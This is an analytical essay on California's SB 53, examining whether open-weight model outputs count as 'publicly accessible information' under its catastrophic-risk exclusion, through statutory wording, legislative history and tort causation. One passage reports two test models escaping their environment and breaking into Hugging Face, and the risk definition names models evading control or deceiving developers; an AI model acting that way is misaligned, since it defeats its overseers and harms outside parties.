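# Whether open-weight model outputs count as publicly accessible information under California's SB 53

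## What SB 53 asks of AI developers and where open-weight models come in

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a law on the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Companies that build such models must explain how they assess and manage the risk of a catastrophe, and must report certain incidents to the state. Much of what they must explain depends on the law's definition of "catastrophic risk", which excludes risks from some information that the public can already get.

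Suppose a company offers its newest model only through its own website. Before launch, its testers find that the model can guide a user through serious work on a biological weapon. One of them downloads a model that another company has published for anyone to run, asks it the same questions, and gets about the same help. Does the first company still have to treat what its own model can do as a catastrophic risk?

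Under the text of the law, the downloadable model does not affect whether the exclusion applies. The exclusion covers only information that is also publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". The law defines a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to many different tasks. The downloaded model in the example fits this definition, so its answers do not count as the public source, although a textbook with the same content would.

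That short answer leaves a lot open. Some sources are hard to classify, such as a web page filled with a model's output. The definition also requires that the model "materially contribute" to the harm, and a company could argue that its model contributes little if the same help is available elsewhere. Federal bills use different wording. SB 53 also lets each developer write its own risk thresholds, and a developer may take other companies' models into account when setting them. California may also have picked the wrong comparison.

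### Who the law covers and what they owe

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's public archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets different duties for large frontier developers than for other frontier developers.

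| Duty | Who owes it | Where catastrophic risk comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework, comply with it and review it yearly | Large frontier developers | The framework describes the developer's thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and its mitigations |
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers | Large developers add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results |
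| Send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Large frontier developers | The summaries cover assessments of catastrophic risk |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | All frontier developers | Two of the four kinds of incident refer to catastrophic risk |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement | All frontier developers | The ban covers statements about catastrophic risk and its management; for large developers it also covers compliance with their own framework |

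The ban on false statements does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and is capped at $1 million. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that has trained a frontier model must publish a transparency report but doesn't face this penalty if it fails to. Private parties cannot sue over noncompliance, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes, though the whistleblower provisions allow employees to sue.

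SB 53 treats an incident as reportable only if it involves tampering with or theft of model weights that leads to death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This did not trigger SB 53, according to Politico reporting relayed in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI disclosed the episode voluntarily, then asked the state to extend the law to models still in training.

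SB 53 does not exempt openly released models from any of these requirements. The statute's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for copying and modification, so a company that releases the weights of a model above the computing threshold must publish the same transparency report as one that offers its model only through its own servers. A company that has trained only models below the threshold has none of the duties in the table, however capable those models are.

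Trade groups objected to this gap before the final vote. Their letter, included in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small firm can build an influential and potentially risky model. The groups also wanted the bill to end a developer's obligations once an unaffiliated party has substantially modified its model, which matters a lot for open releases. The enacted text has no such clause. The Legislature did concede in the act's opening findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must also recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions of covered models and developers, with input from the open-source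 community and others.

So even when none of the law's duties apply to an open-weight model, a covered company may want to cite that model when assessing its own.

### The definition of catastrophic risk

The definition has several parts, and a risk must meet all of them:

1. The risk is foreseeable and material.
2. It comes from a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model.
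3. That activity will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.
4. The harm arises from a single incident.
5. In that incident the model does at least one of three things. It provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Or it acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it evades the control of its developer or user.

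SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires both harm above a set threshold and one of the listed kinds of conduct. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an otherwise useful explainer, lists the casualty figure alongside the kinds of conduct as if any one of them were enough. Expert help with a weapon that could foreseeably injure ten people and do little property damage is outside the definition. A collapse in a company's share price is also outside it, because lost equity value does not count as property damage.

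The statute does not define "expert-level assistance". The best available clue to what legislators meant is the committee's explanation that each of the three kinds of conduct would have required expert-level knowledge before frontier models existed. The committee gives the example of a search engine, which might direct someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, whereas a frontier model can synthesize the information and guide the user through making one. On that account, the phrase refers to the kind of help a human expert would give. Working through a problem with someone, as a specialist would, probably qualifies, but just finding a fact for them does not. Nothing in the phrase implies that help is less expert if a second model can also supply it.

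Three things then come out of the definition:

- risk from information that a frontier model outputs, if the same information is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from somewhere other than a foundation model (the public-information exclusion);
- risk from lawful activity of the federal government;
- risk from harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it.

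The codified section, 22757.11, has the same wording in the copy that Counsel Stack hosts. The committee lists the public-information exclusion among the late amendments that narrowed the bill in response to its opponents. The exclusion concerns information, so it mainly affects the weapons branch. A cyberattack that a model carries out by itself is conduct, and it does not become public information because a library book describes the same technique. The whistleblower chapter repeats the whole definition, including the exclusion, but applies it to foundation models generally. An employee of a frontier developer can therefore be protected when reporting a danger from a model below the computing threshold.

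### What leaving a risk out does

SB 53 does not prohibit the release of dangerous models. Its predecessor, SB 1047, would have prohibited release where the risk was unreasonable, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, whose final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach, which SB 53 follows. The committee called the bill "very light-touch" and noted that it sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* likewise describes the law as relying on transparency and disclosure rather than restrictions on capability.

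The exclusion for publicly accessible information has a modest effect under SB 53. If a company's model can recite a hazardous procedure that a public reference work already contains in much the same form, the company may leave that risk out of the thresholds in its framework, its published assessment summaries and its reports to the Office of Emergency Services. The exclusion does not permit the company to cause harm. Under the act, its duties add to those under other laws and relieve nobody of them, so a victim, a prosecutor or a federal agency would keep any claims they already had.

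*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, at a time when the companies hold much of the relevant expertise. If the exclusion for publicly accessible information is read broadly, the public loses some of that evidence, because the state learns less about what the strongest models can do in the fields it worries about. If it is read narrowly, companies have to document assistance from their models that may add little risk. That burden looks small compared with the loss of evidence, as long as it only means adding a paragraph to a report.

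The public-information exclusion may become more important. In November 2026 Newsom released recommendations from an expert panel that would let officials order an emergency shutdown of AI systems they deem dangerous, require independent auditors to test models, and cut the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Later that month, the governor said his administration had drafted the legislation and wanted it passed before he leaves office, Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. If lawmakers tie such powers to the existing definition of catastrophic risk, the exclusion will affect when those powers apply as well as what developers must document.

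### Open-weight and closed models

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and users send requests to a service run by the developer or a licensee. The operator can therefore watch for suspicious requests, refuse them, close accounts, add a filter months after launch, or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights as files that anyone can download, run on private machines and change. According to the committee's analysis, which uses the looser term "open-source", such tools are more transparent because independent experts can examine how they work, but people can easily alter them for harmful ends.

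Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible in practice, because deleting the original download page does not remove the copies other people have made. A developer that discovers a dangerous capability after release can publish a safer version, but users can keep running the old one. Consistent with this, SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer protects "unreleased" weights from theft or tampering, but not how it secures weights that are already public.

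This difference makes open-weight models important to the comparison in the opening example. If the tester had found the same help in a rival's closed model, the rival could remove it the next week, and the comparison would no longer hold. Help from a downloaded model stays available as long as somebody keeps a copy.

### Baseline, uplift and marginal risk

Arguments about such comparisons rely on three notions, which a household repair can illustrate. Imagine 100 people, each trying to fix a dripping tap. With no help, 20 succeed. With a printed manual, 50 do. With the manual and a patient plumber on the phone, 70 do. (The numbers are invented.)

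The baseline is the help people are assumed to have already. Uplift is the improvement over that baseline:

uplift = success rate with the new help − success rate with the baseline alone

The manual and the plumber together provide an uplift of 50 percentage points over no help at all. For people who already own the manual, the plumber adds 20 points. Suppose an equally good second plumber was already on the line, so that 70 people would have managed without the first. If the first plumber only repeats the same advice, the uplift is zero because the baseline has risen, even though the first plumber knows as much as before.

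Marginal risk is the risk of harm that a model adds to what exists without it. It depends partly on uplift, but also on factors such as how many people would attempt the harmful task, how much damage a success would do, and what else stands in their way. A large uplift in a test therefore need not mean a large marginal risk. Definitions also differ on whether "what exists without it" includes other AI models already in circulation.

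California's working group told policymakers to focus on marginal risk. In the passage that the committee quotes, the group asks whether foundation models create risks beyond those of "prior technologies", such as search engines. SB 53's exclusion uses a similar baseline, since it counts information available from books and ordinary websites but not from other foundation models. However, the working group was asking about foundation models as a class, while a company under SB 53 has to assess one model at a time, often in a market where several others can do much the same thing.

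## What counts as "a source other than a foundation model"

The public-information exclusion, section 22757.11(c)(2)(A) in AGORA's copy of the enacted text, has four phrases to interpret: "information", "otherwise publicly accessible", "in a substantially similar form" and "from a source other than a foundation model". The act defines "foundation model" but not the other terms, so a court would start from their ordinary meaning.

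### The words of the clause

The exclusion applies to individual risks, so a developer can't exempt a whole model by showing that a library holds most of the information the model can provide. For example, the assessment may exclude the risk from a model reciting a reference work but still include the risk from it advising a user whose first attempt failed.

Advice that corrects a person's mistakes as they work may be more than "information", even though that word seems to cover everything a model writes. The same subdivision describes the danger in the weapons branch as "expert-level assistance", and courts usually presume that a legislature means different things when it uses different words in one provision.

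"Otherwise" means from somewhere other than the frontier model's own output. Without that word, a company could argue that information is publicly accessible because its own chatbot provides it to the public.

"Publicly accessible" is vaguer. A free article or a book on open shelves qualifies, and a journal behind a subscription probably does too, because anyone can pay for it. An invitation-only forum and a report that survives in a single archive are harder to classify. The phrase sets no test of skill, so a text can be publicly accessible even if only a specialist would know that it exists or could follow it. It also sets no cut-off date. A new method published in a journal next year would raise the baseline of public information and let a developer exclude a little more, but the release of a new model would not.

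The requirement of a "substantially similar form" makes presentation matter as well as content. A paraphrase easily meets the requirement, and a summary that keeps all the steps probably does too. Translations are harder to classify, because a Russian manual and an English answer may have the same content but are hardly alike in form to a reader who doesn't know Russian. The tool that reader would use to translate the manual may also be a foundation model.

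### "Foundation" and "frontier"

The exclusion covers information that a frontier model outputs, but the other source of that information must be something other than a foundation model. Every frontier model is a foundation model, but most foundation models fall below the computing threshold for frontier models. The definition of a foundation model has no computing minimum and doesn't depend on the model's age, its price or who holds the weights. A general-purpose open-weight model that runs on an old laptop meets this definition, so under SB 53 the outputs of small and old open models don't count toward the baseline of publicly accessible information either.

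A developer might answer that the drafters used "frontier model" and "foundation model" loosely, and some legislative papers would support this. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of July 16, 2025 opens by describing "frontier" or "foundation" models together as the largest and most powerful AI systems in development. The committee's floor analysis of the September text kept that sentence. If the terms were interchangeable, "foundation model" in the exclusion might refer only to models above the threshold, and a smaller open-weight model would then count as a public source.

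The act does not use "foundation model" and "frontier model" interchangeably. Its incident-reporting section encourages developers to report incidents with "foundation models that are not frontier models", a phrase that would describe nothing if the two terms meant the same thing. It also requires the Department of Technology to consider whether "frontier model" still applies to foundation models at the frontier. Because the act defines both terms and uses them for different things, a loosely worded sentence in a staff summary is weak evidence that they are synonyms.

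Courts also try to read a statute so that every word has an effect. If the Legislature had stopped after "substantially similar form", anything public would have counted, and a developer could plausibly have included the answers of a model that anyone can download. The last phrase obviously serves to exclude those answers. Reading it only to stop a developer from citing the model under assessment would make it redundant, because "otherwise" already does that. And if the drafters had wanted to exclude only the output of other frontier models, they could have written "frontier model", a term they used at the start of the same sentence.

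The practice of reading exceptions narrowly supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. Courts apply it to protective laws so that an exception does not defeat the rule, and here it would keep a doubtful risk in the assessment. A company could reasonably reply that the exclusion is part of a definition, so it marks the law's boundary rather than creating an exception. It could also argue that companies deserve fair notice of what they must disclose, since a violation can cost a million dollars, and that the Legislature added the clause as a concession, which a narrow reading would partly undo. These replies have force where the wording is vague, as with "substantially similar", but little where the act defines the term.

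Two of the legislative findings bear on the choice of word. Finding (k) describes a need to alert the public to serious risks from "the very most advanced" AI systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. If a small open-weight model could remove a frontier model's help from the assessment, the public would hear less about the most advanced systems. Keeping the small model out of the baseline does not burden its maker, since all the duties fall on the frontier developer. The warning in finding (n) about models from behind the frontier fits this reading, because it would be odd to treat such models as a possible threat in the findings but as part of a harmless baseline in the definition.

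A company could argue that both findings support the opposite conclusion, because a danger that small models already pose is not a frontier danger, and finding (n) leaves it for later legislation. A sensible legislature might want that. However, findings can help a court choose between two meanings of an unclear word, and "foundation model" is clear on this point.

### How the wording came about

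The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the vetoed predecessor of SB 53, contained a similar exclusion. It would have regulated "critical harm" from "covered models", but it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources "other than a covered model or covered model derivative". An earlier draft required only that the information be "otherwise publicly accessible". Legislators added the limit on sources during the bill's passage, which suggests the wording was deliberate.

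SB 1047 would have given a different answer on small open-weight models. Until 2027, a covered model under that bill was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or one made by fine-tuning a covered model above a lower threshold. A "derivative" included unmodified copies of a covered model and copies with lighter changes. A downloaded copy of a very large model therefore could not have served as the public source, but a cheaper open-weight model not derived from a covered model could have. SB 53 ruled that out by replacing "covered model" with "foundation model". Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and the change looks deliberate because it falls on the words that decide the question, although the committee papers do not explain it.

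SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's qualifiers "reasonably" and "by an ordinary person". A commenter under the forum post *my takes on sb 1047* objected to the common claim that SB 1047 excused all public information, because a developer could still be liable for public information that an ordinary person could not reasonably get. A specialist paper in an obscure collection might have failed that test, but it probably qualifies under SB 53 as long as the model's answer resembles it in form. The enacted exclusion therefore covers more expert publications than SB 1047's did, though it covers less model output.

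SB 53 had no such exclusion in the summer of 2025. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a press release of July 9, announced the amendments that turned the bill into a transparency law for the largest AI companies. A week later, the committee described the amended text, which defined catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through a "dangerous capability" of a foundation model. These capabilities included giving expert-level assistance with a weapon and the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The definitions did not mention public information. A company had to explain how, if at all, it left some foundation models out of its safety protocol because they posed no material catastrophic risk. It could perhaps have argued there that libraries or other models offered the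 same help, but it would have had to make that argument openly.

The exclusion was added in the amendments of September 5, 2025, as one of several concessions to the bill's opponents. According to a later California Legislature floor analysis, these amendments enacted the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. They also removed foundation models below the computing threshold from the bill's scope, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes. The drafters were therefore replacing "foundation" with "frontier" in the main definitions when they wrote a clause that contains both terms, and they may have written "foundation" there by mistake. But the term cannot simply have been left over from the July text, which had no such clause.

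It is less clear exactly what the opponents wanted. In a letter excerpted in one floor analysis, the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, had complained that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague and covered hypothetical scenarios. In their letter on small developers and modified models, the trade groups also raised trade secrets and penalties. Neither excerpt includes a request to exclude public information. The record supports calling the clause a concession, but it contains no official explanation of which risks the drafters meant to concede.

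### Summaries that change the answer

Summaries of the exclusion may mislead readers about the rule. The committee's own synopsis describes an exemption for information "in substantially the same form as a publicly available source" without specifying the kind of source, though the full clause appears one page later in the same document. The floor analysis that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared from the same amendments has only the short version. On that wording, a company could argue that a model on a public download page is a publicly available source.

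The law firm Akerman shortens the exclusion further in a client alert on Illinois's SB 315, a bill whose definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's. It summarizes the definition as excluding harms "based on publicly accessible information". This is adequate for a reader who wants a general account of the bill, but it omits "a source other than a foundation model", the phrase that matters to a developer deciding whether to cite an open-weight model.

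A forum summary, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, makes a subtler error. It keeps the idea of a source but describes information that people can get "without a frontier model", rather than without a foundation model. Most models that people run at home are below the frontier threshold, so their output would count under this wording.

| Wording | A textbook | An open-weight model below the thresholds | An open-weight model above them |
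|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as passed (California Legislature) | Counts if an ordinary person could reasonably get it | Counts on the same condition, unless it derives from a covered model | Does not count |
| SB 53 as enacted (AGORA) | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |
| Short versions (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection; Akerman) | Counts | Arguably counts | Arguably counts |
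| Forum version (*What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*) | Counts | Counts | Does not count |

### Downloaded models and a company's own earlier releases

Suppose that a user downloads an open-weight model, disconnects the laptop from the internet and asks the model a question. The exclusion clearly doesn't apply to the answer, because the model is a foundation model wherever it runs. A developer would argue that the source is the file, since anyone can download the weights from a public website, just as they can a book, and no company stands between the user and the answer. But the file contains numbers, and nobody can read the answer in it until a computer runs the model, so in any readable form the information comes from the model.

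A developer may do better to rely on the source behind an open-weight model's output than on the output itself. These models often restate material from a book or web page, and if the developer can find that source, it may qualify by itself. The developer can use the model to help search for the source, but must then check that the source contains the answer in similar form, because a model can combine material that no single source sets out.

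The same wording applies to a company that publishes the weights of its own frontier models. Suppose it published one model last year and now wants to publish a more capable successor that gives the same answers to some hazardous questions. The company's best argument is that nobody can recall the copies of the old model, so on those questions the new release gives people nothing they lack. But the clause rules out "a foundation model" as the source, with no exception for the developer's own models or for ones already in circulation. If earlier releases counted, a company could also create its own public source by publishing one model and then comparing the next one to it.

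The company may still describe the overlap in its transparency report, but it can't use the exclusion as a reason to leave the risk out. If the successor is only a light revision, the company may not need to write a new report. A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides which changes are substantial enough to require one. Other words in the definition determine whether a release can "materially contribute" to harm when an older model would have given the same help.

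### Model-written text on a public page

Someone asks an open-weight model a question and posts the answer on a blog. Later, a frontier developer sees its new model give much the same answer and finds the blog post. Is the source of the information the blog or the model?

The grammar favors counting the blog as a source other than a foundation model. The clause concerns information accessible "from" a source, which most naturally means the place where people get it, and a blog is not a foundation model. Its readers don't need a model, suitable hardware or skill at asking questions. The opposite reading would also be very hard to apply. Nobody can reliably tell which web pages a model wrote, so a developer would have to investigate the authorship of every page it wanted to cite. That reading could also exclude a published paper that biologists drafted with a model's help and checked in a laboratory,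 which makes little sense.

But "source" can also mean origin, as when a journalist protects a source. A court would have a good reason to prefer this meaning, because if pasting a model's answer on a website made it public information, the limit on sources would protect against very little. Anyone could post the answer, including an employee of the company that benefits. Open-weight models make this even easier, since no operator can refuse the question or trace the account behind it.

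The reading based on access seems better for text that somebody published independently, because the clause is about what the public can get. Other parts of the act limit abuse of this reading. If the published text came from the model under assessment, the information is arguably not "otherwise" accessible, since it became public only through that model's output. A company that planted the page would also struggle to show that a misleading public statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Neither limit applies when an unrelated person posts a rival model's answer.

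Published answers are therefore the main way the output of open-weight models could enter SB 53's comparison, but they cover only a small part of what a model can produce. A blog counts as a source only for the answer as posted, not for the answers the model could have given to follow-up questions. A website that generates a new answer for each visitor doesn't help the developer either, because the visitor is using a model.

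### Specialized biology models

Some AI models work only on biological data. They may take in protein or DNA sequences and produce new sequences, predicted structures or scores. Several research groups have published the weights of such models. If these models are not foundation models under the statute, their outputs could count as a public source.

A foundation model must meet all three conditions of the definition, and a developer could argue that a protein model fails each one because it learned from one kind of data, produces one kind of output, and is used in only one science. An opponent could dispute at least two of these points, since protein sequences from across the living world are broad in their own way, and predicting a structure is a different task from designing a new protein. Researchers often call these systems foundation models, but a statutory definition overrides professional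 usage.

"Generality of output" is the hardest condition for narrow sequence models to meet. A model that can output only sequences does not look general compared with one that writes essays and computer code, so on the best reading it probably falls outside the definition of a foundation model. A general language model further trained on biology papers probably still meets the definition, since it was built for general output and keeps that ability. Systems that combine the two types of model could be argued either way.

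An open-weight biology tool's output could therefore shrink the risk that a frontier developer has to report, even though the tool might be more hazardous in some respects than a general chatbot. Legislators had reason to think about specialized systems. Newsom warned in his veto message on SB 1047 that smaller, specialized models might become as dangerous as the large ones, or more so. The committee's September analysis describes a drug-discovery system that researchers altered in 2022 to favor toxicity and that then generated thousands of potential chemical agents within hours. Such a system would probably not meet the definition of a foundation model either.

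The gap is smaller in practice than it looks, because the publicly accessible information must be in a similar form. A biology tool returns a sequence or a number, while a frontier model mostly explains and advises. A string of letters isn't substantially similar to a plain-language plan for using it. The gap matters when a frontier model produces the same technical outputs as the specialized tool, such as sequences. A developer would then have a respectable claim, and it would be easier to make under SB 53 than under SB 1047, where one could have objected that an ordinary person cannot reasonably get such results from a tool made for specialists.

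### Assembled facts and troubleshooting

Much of what a frontier model adds is the arrangement of existing information. A harmless example is repairing a 1950s radio. The parts list is in a scanned manual, the wiring diagram is on a collectors' forum, and a warning about one dangerous component is in a 1961 magazine. A model combines these into a single ordered guide and resolves the contradictions between them. Every fact in the guide was public, but it is an open question whether the guide itself was.

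The developer can argue that "information" means facts, so a list of public facts is still public information. It can also argue that "a source" may well mean several sources, since California's codes generally let the singular include the plural. These arguments are reasonable when the answer only lightly combines public material. Few people would say that an answer joining two chapters of one handbook has taken on a new form.

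The argument fails when the information needs heavier assembly. Forty scattered documents are not "in a substantially similar form" to one ordered guide, even if they contain everything in it. The committee draws the same line when it contrasts a search engine with a frontier model. If scattered facts were enough, the exclusion would remove the committee's own central example of what the law is for. The developer should therefore look for a public source in which most of the information is already assembled. If it finds none, the risk stays in the assessment.

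In the radio example, the user has followed the finished guide, but the set hums and receives no stations. The user describes the hum and answers the model's question about what happens when one component is disconnected. The user then finds the fault with the model's help, through a conversation that no public page contains.

A developer could still call each reply information, since a model outputs only text, images or other data. It could add that some assistance must also be information, because otherwise the exclusion would remove nothing from the weapons branch of the definition. That is correct, and it rules out the simplest version of the opposing view, that assistance is never information. If expert help consists of reciting a passage from a reference work, the exclusion can apply.

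Live troubleshooting is different because its value lies in fitting the reply to one person's particular failure. A public text can't be similar in form to a reply that depends on what the user has just reported. There is some overlap, such as when a manual's table of common faults lists the same symptom and remedy. Beyond that, the exclusion probably does not cover troubleshooting, either because it is more than "information" or because it has no public counterpart in similar form. The second ground is safer because it does not depend on where information ends and assistance begins. Akerman considers "expert-level assistance" ambiguous in the Illinois bill, and California uses the same phrase.

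Testing a model only on single questions with short answers will understate how much it adds to public sources. To use the exclusion with any confidence, a developer would need to compare the help the model gives across whole tasks, including after something goes wrong, with what a person could find in public sources alone.

### Who could settle the meaning

As of mid-November 2026, no court or state agency appears to have published an interpretation of the exclusion, including the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services. The act makes early guidance unlikely. A test case over the civil penalty depends on the Attorney General's priorities, although a whistleblower's lawsuit could also bring the definition before a court. The Office of Emergency Services can issue regulations that accept federal incident-reporting standards in place of the state's own, but that power does not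 extend to defining catastrophic risk.

Outsiders may also find it hard to tell when a company has used the exclusion. A company that redacts part of a published document must describe the character of the redaction, justify it and keep the full text for five years, but it has no similar duty to disclose that it left out a risk because it considers the information public. The summaries of risk from internal use are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly reports, but these will contain anonymized and aggregated information about safety incidents and are unlikely to show how anyone interpreted a definition.

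For now, the companies' own lawyers decide what the exclusion means. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an article for general counsel, advises them to define the act's undefined terms for themselves. Its example is "discover", which determines when the deadline for reporting an incident starts to run, but the advice applies equally to "substantially similar form". Two large developers could adopt different meanings in good faith, so their published assessments would not be comparable. Ziosi and colleagues expect California's early implementation choices to shape its management of AI risk for years. The working meaning of this exclusion may likewise become fixed by habit before any official considers it.

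Outside auditors may have to take a position sooner. In 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. An auditor who checks a developer's risk assessment against SB 53 would need to know whether the developer was allowed to leave something out. The auditor's view would not bind a court, but it would be independent of the developer's.

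The Department of Technology's yearly review may not address the problem, because the act lists only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" for it to consider, not "catastrophic risk" or "foundation model". A new definition of "frontier model" would change which models' output can qualify for the exclusion, but the bar on citing other foundation models would remain until the Legislature amended it.

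## Whether a model contributes materially when another would have given the same help

A developer that can't use the exclusion can still argue from the main definition. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, a catastrophic risk must be "material", and the developer's work on the model must "materially contribute" to the harm. Suppose an attacker gets expert help from a closed model, and an open-weight model would have given the same help. The closed model's developer can argue that its model didn't contribute materially because the attack would have happened anyway. This is the strongest argument for still comparing the closed model with open-weight models. It doesn't depend on the open model's answers being public information, so the words "other than a foundation model" don't directly block it.

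The act doesn't define what it means to contribute to something that would have happened anyway. California courts have dealt with this question for decades in tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. SB 53 is not a tort statute and contains no instruction to use tort rules, so they apply only by analogy.

The analogy has some support. Under finding (p) of the act, safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, which is the language of negligence law. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that tort law will largely govern frontier AI development until stronger regulation arrives. In *In re Ethan C.* (2012), the Supreme Court of California also applied the normal concepts of legal causation from tort law to decide when a parent has "caused" a child's death under a child-welfare law.

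### The but-for test

Under the simplest test of causation, conduct caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened but for that conduct. This test works well for most accidents, but it fails when more than one cause was sufficient on its own.

Suppose two campers on opposite sides of a wood each leave a fire burning, and the fires spread, meet and destroy a cabin. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so under the but-for test neither camper caused the loss.

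The same thing can happen with AI models. If an attacker consults five models and each gives enough help by itself, each company can argue that its model didn't contribute materially because any of the other four would have been enough. A sixth such model would strengthen each company's argument without making the attacker any less dangerous.

### California's substantial-factor test

California courts use a broader test. In *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), a 12-year-old boy who could not swim drowned after a neighbor's son rocked and overturned their paddleboard. The jury found the neighbors negligent but decided that their negligence had not caused the death. The Supreme Court of California thought the but-for instruction had probably misled the jurors into focusing on the boy's inability to swim. It disapproved that instruction in favor of one under which jurors decide whether the conduct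 was a "substantial factor" in bringing about the harm.

The court also endorsed an existing rule for cases like the two fires, where either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. A defendant in such a case can't escape liability by showing that identical harm would have occurred without its conduct. The conduct is a cause if it was "a material element and a substantial factor" in the result. This wording is about as close as California tort law comes to SB 53's "materially contribute", and it covers conduct that made no difference to the outcome.

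The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), the current jury instruction, defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would say helped to bring about the harm. The factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. The official notes quote decisions under which even a very minor force counts if it does cause harm. If a court read "materially" in the same way, a developer could not avoid a finding of material contribution by showing that its model supplied only a modest share of the help.

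The but-for test is still part of this broader test. Under an optional last sentence of the instruction, conduct is not a substantial factor if "the same harm would have occurred without that conduct". Judges leave that sentence out when the case involves concurrent independent causes, meaning forces that operate at the same time and would each have been enough alone. In *Viner v. Sweet* (2003), a couple sued their lawyer over the sale of shares in their audiobook company and argued that *Mitchell* had abolished the but-for requirement. The Supreme Court of California disagreed, holding that a claimant must show either that the harm would not have happened without the negligence or that the negligence was a concurrent independent cause.

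*Soule v. General Motors* (1994), which the Judicial Council of California quotes in its notes, is a helpful precedent for developers. A driver blamed a defect in her car for her ankle injuries, and General Motors presented evidence that the crash would have broken her ankles anyway. The court held that the jury should have received a specific instruction on that defense. An AI company would similarly be arguing that the harm would have happened without its model, because a rival model would have given the same help.

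### When the attacker uses both models, and when one stands unused

The exception for sufficient causes applies only when two forces are "actively operating", under the rule that *Viner* quotes from a widely used restatement of American tort law. Whether the exception applies here therefore depends on what the attacker did with the two models.

Suppose the attacker consults both models throughout, and each gives enough help by itself for the attack to succeed. The exception applies because both were operating, so each model is a substantial factor. Under the companion instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a defendant can't avoid responsibility just because something else was also a substantial factor. If the attacker needed some help from each model, the exception isn't necessary, because the attack would have failed if either model had been missing.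 A later appeals court decision on cigarettes, *Major v. R.J. Reynolds* (2017), extends the exception to harms with more than two causes, where some combinations of them would have been enough. That would cover an attacker who used three models when any two would have been enough.

Suppose the attacker uses only the closed model, though the open-weight model is available to download. A file that nobody ran is hard to describe as an actively operating force. The exception then doesn't apply, the but-for test governs, and the developer can again argue that the attacker could have gotten the same help without its model. Oddly, the developer does better if its model gave all the help than if an open model gave the same help alongside it.

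A court could avoid this result by defining "the same harm" narrowly. *Mitchell* quotes a leading treatise that recommends the substantial-factor test for cases where "a similar, but not identical result" would have followed anyway. An attacker who had to use the open model might have struck later or elsewhere and killed different people. People also tend to blame the cause that actually produced the harm. If one person poisons a man's coffee and another shoots him before he drinks it, few people would excuse the shooter because the poison would have killed the man anyway. The jury instruction relies on what a reasonable person would consider a contribution, so it leaves room for this judgment. *Soule* supports the opposite view, and I don't think either line of cases clearly settles the point.

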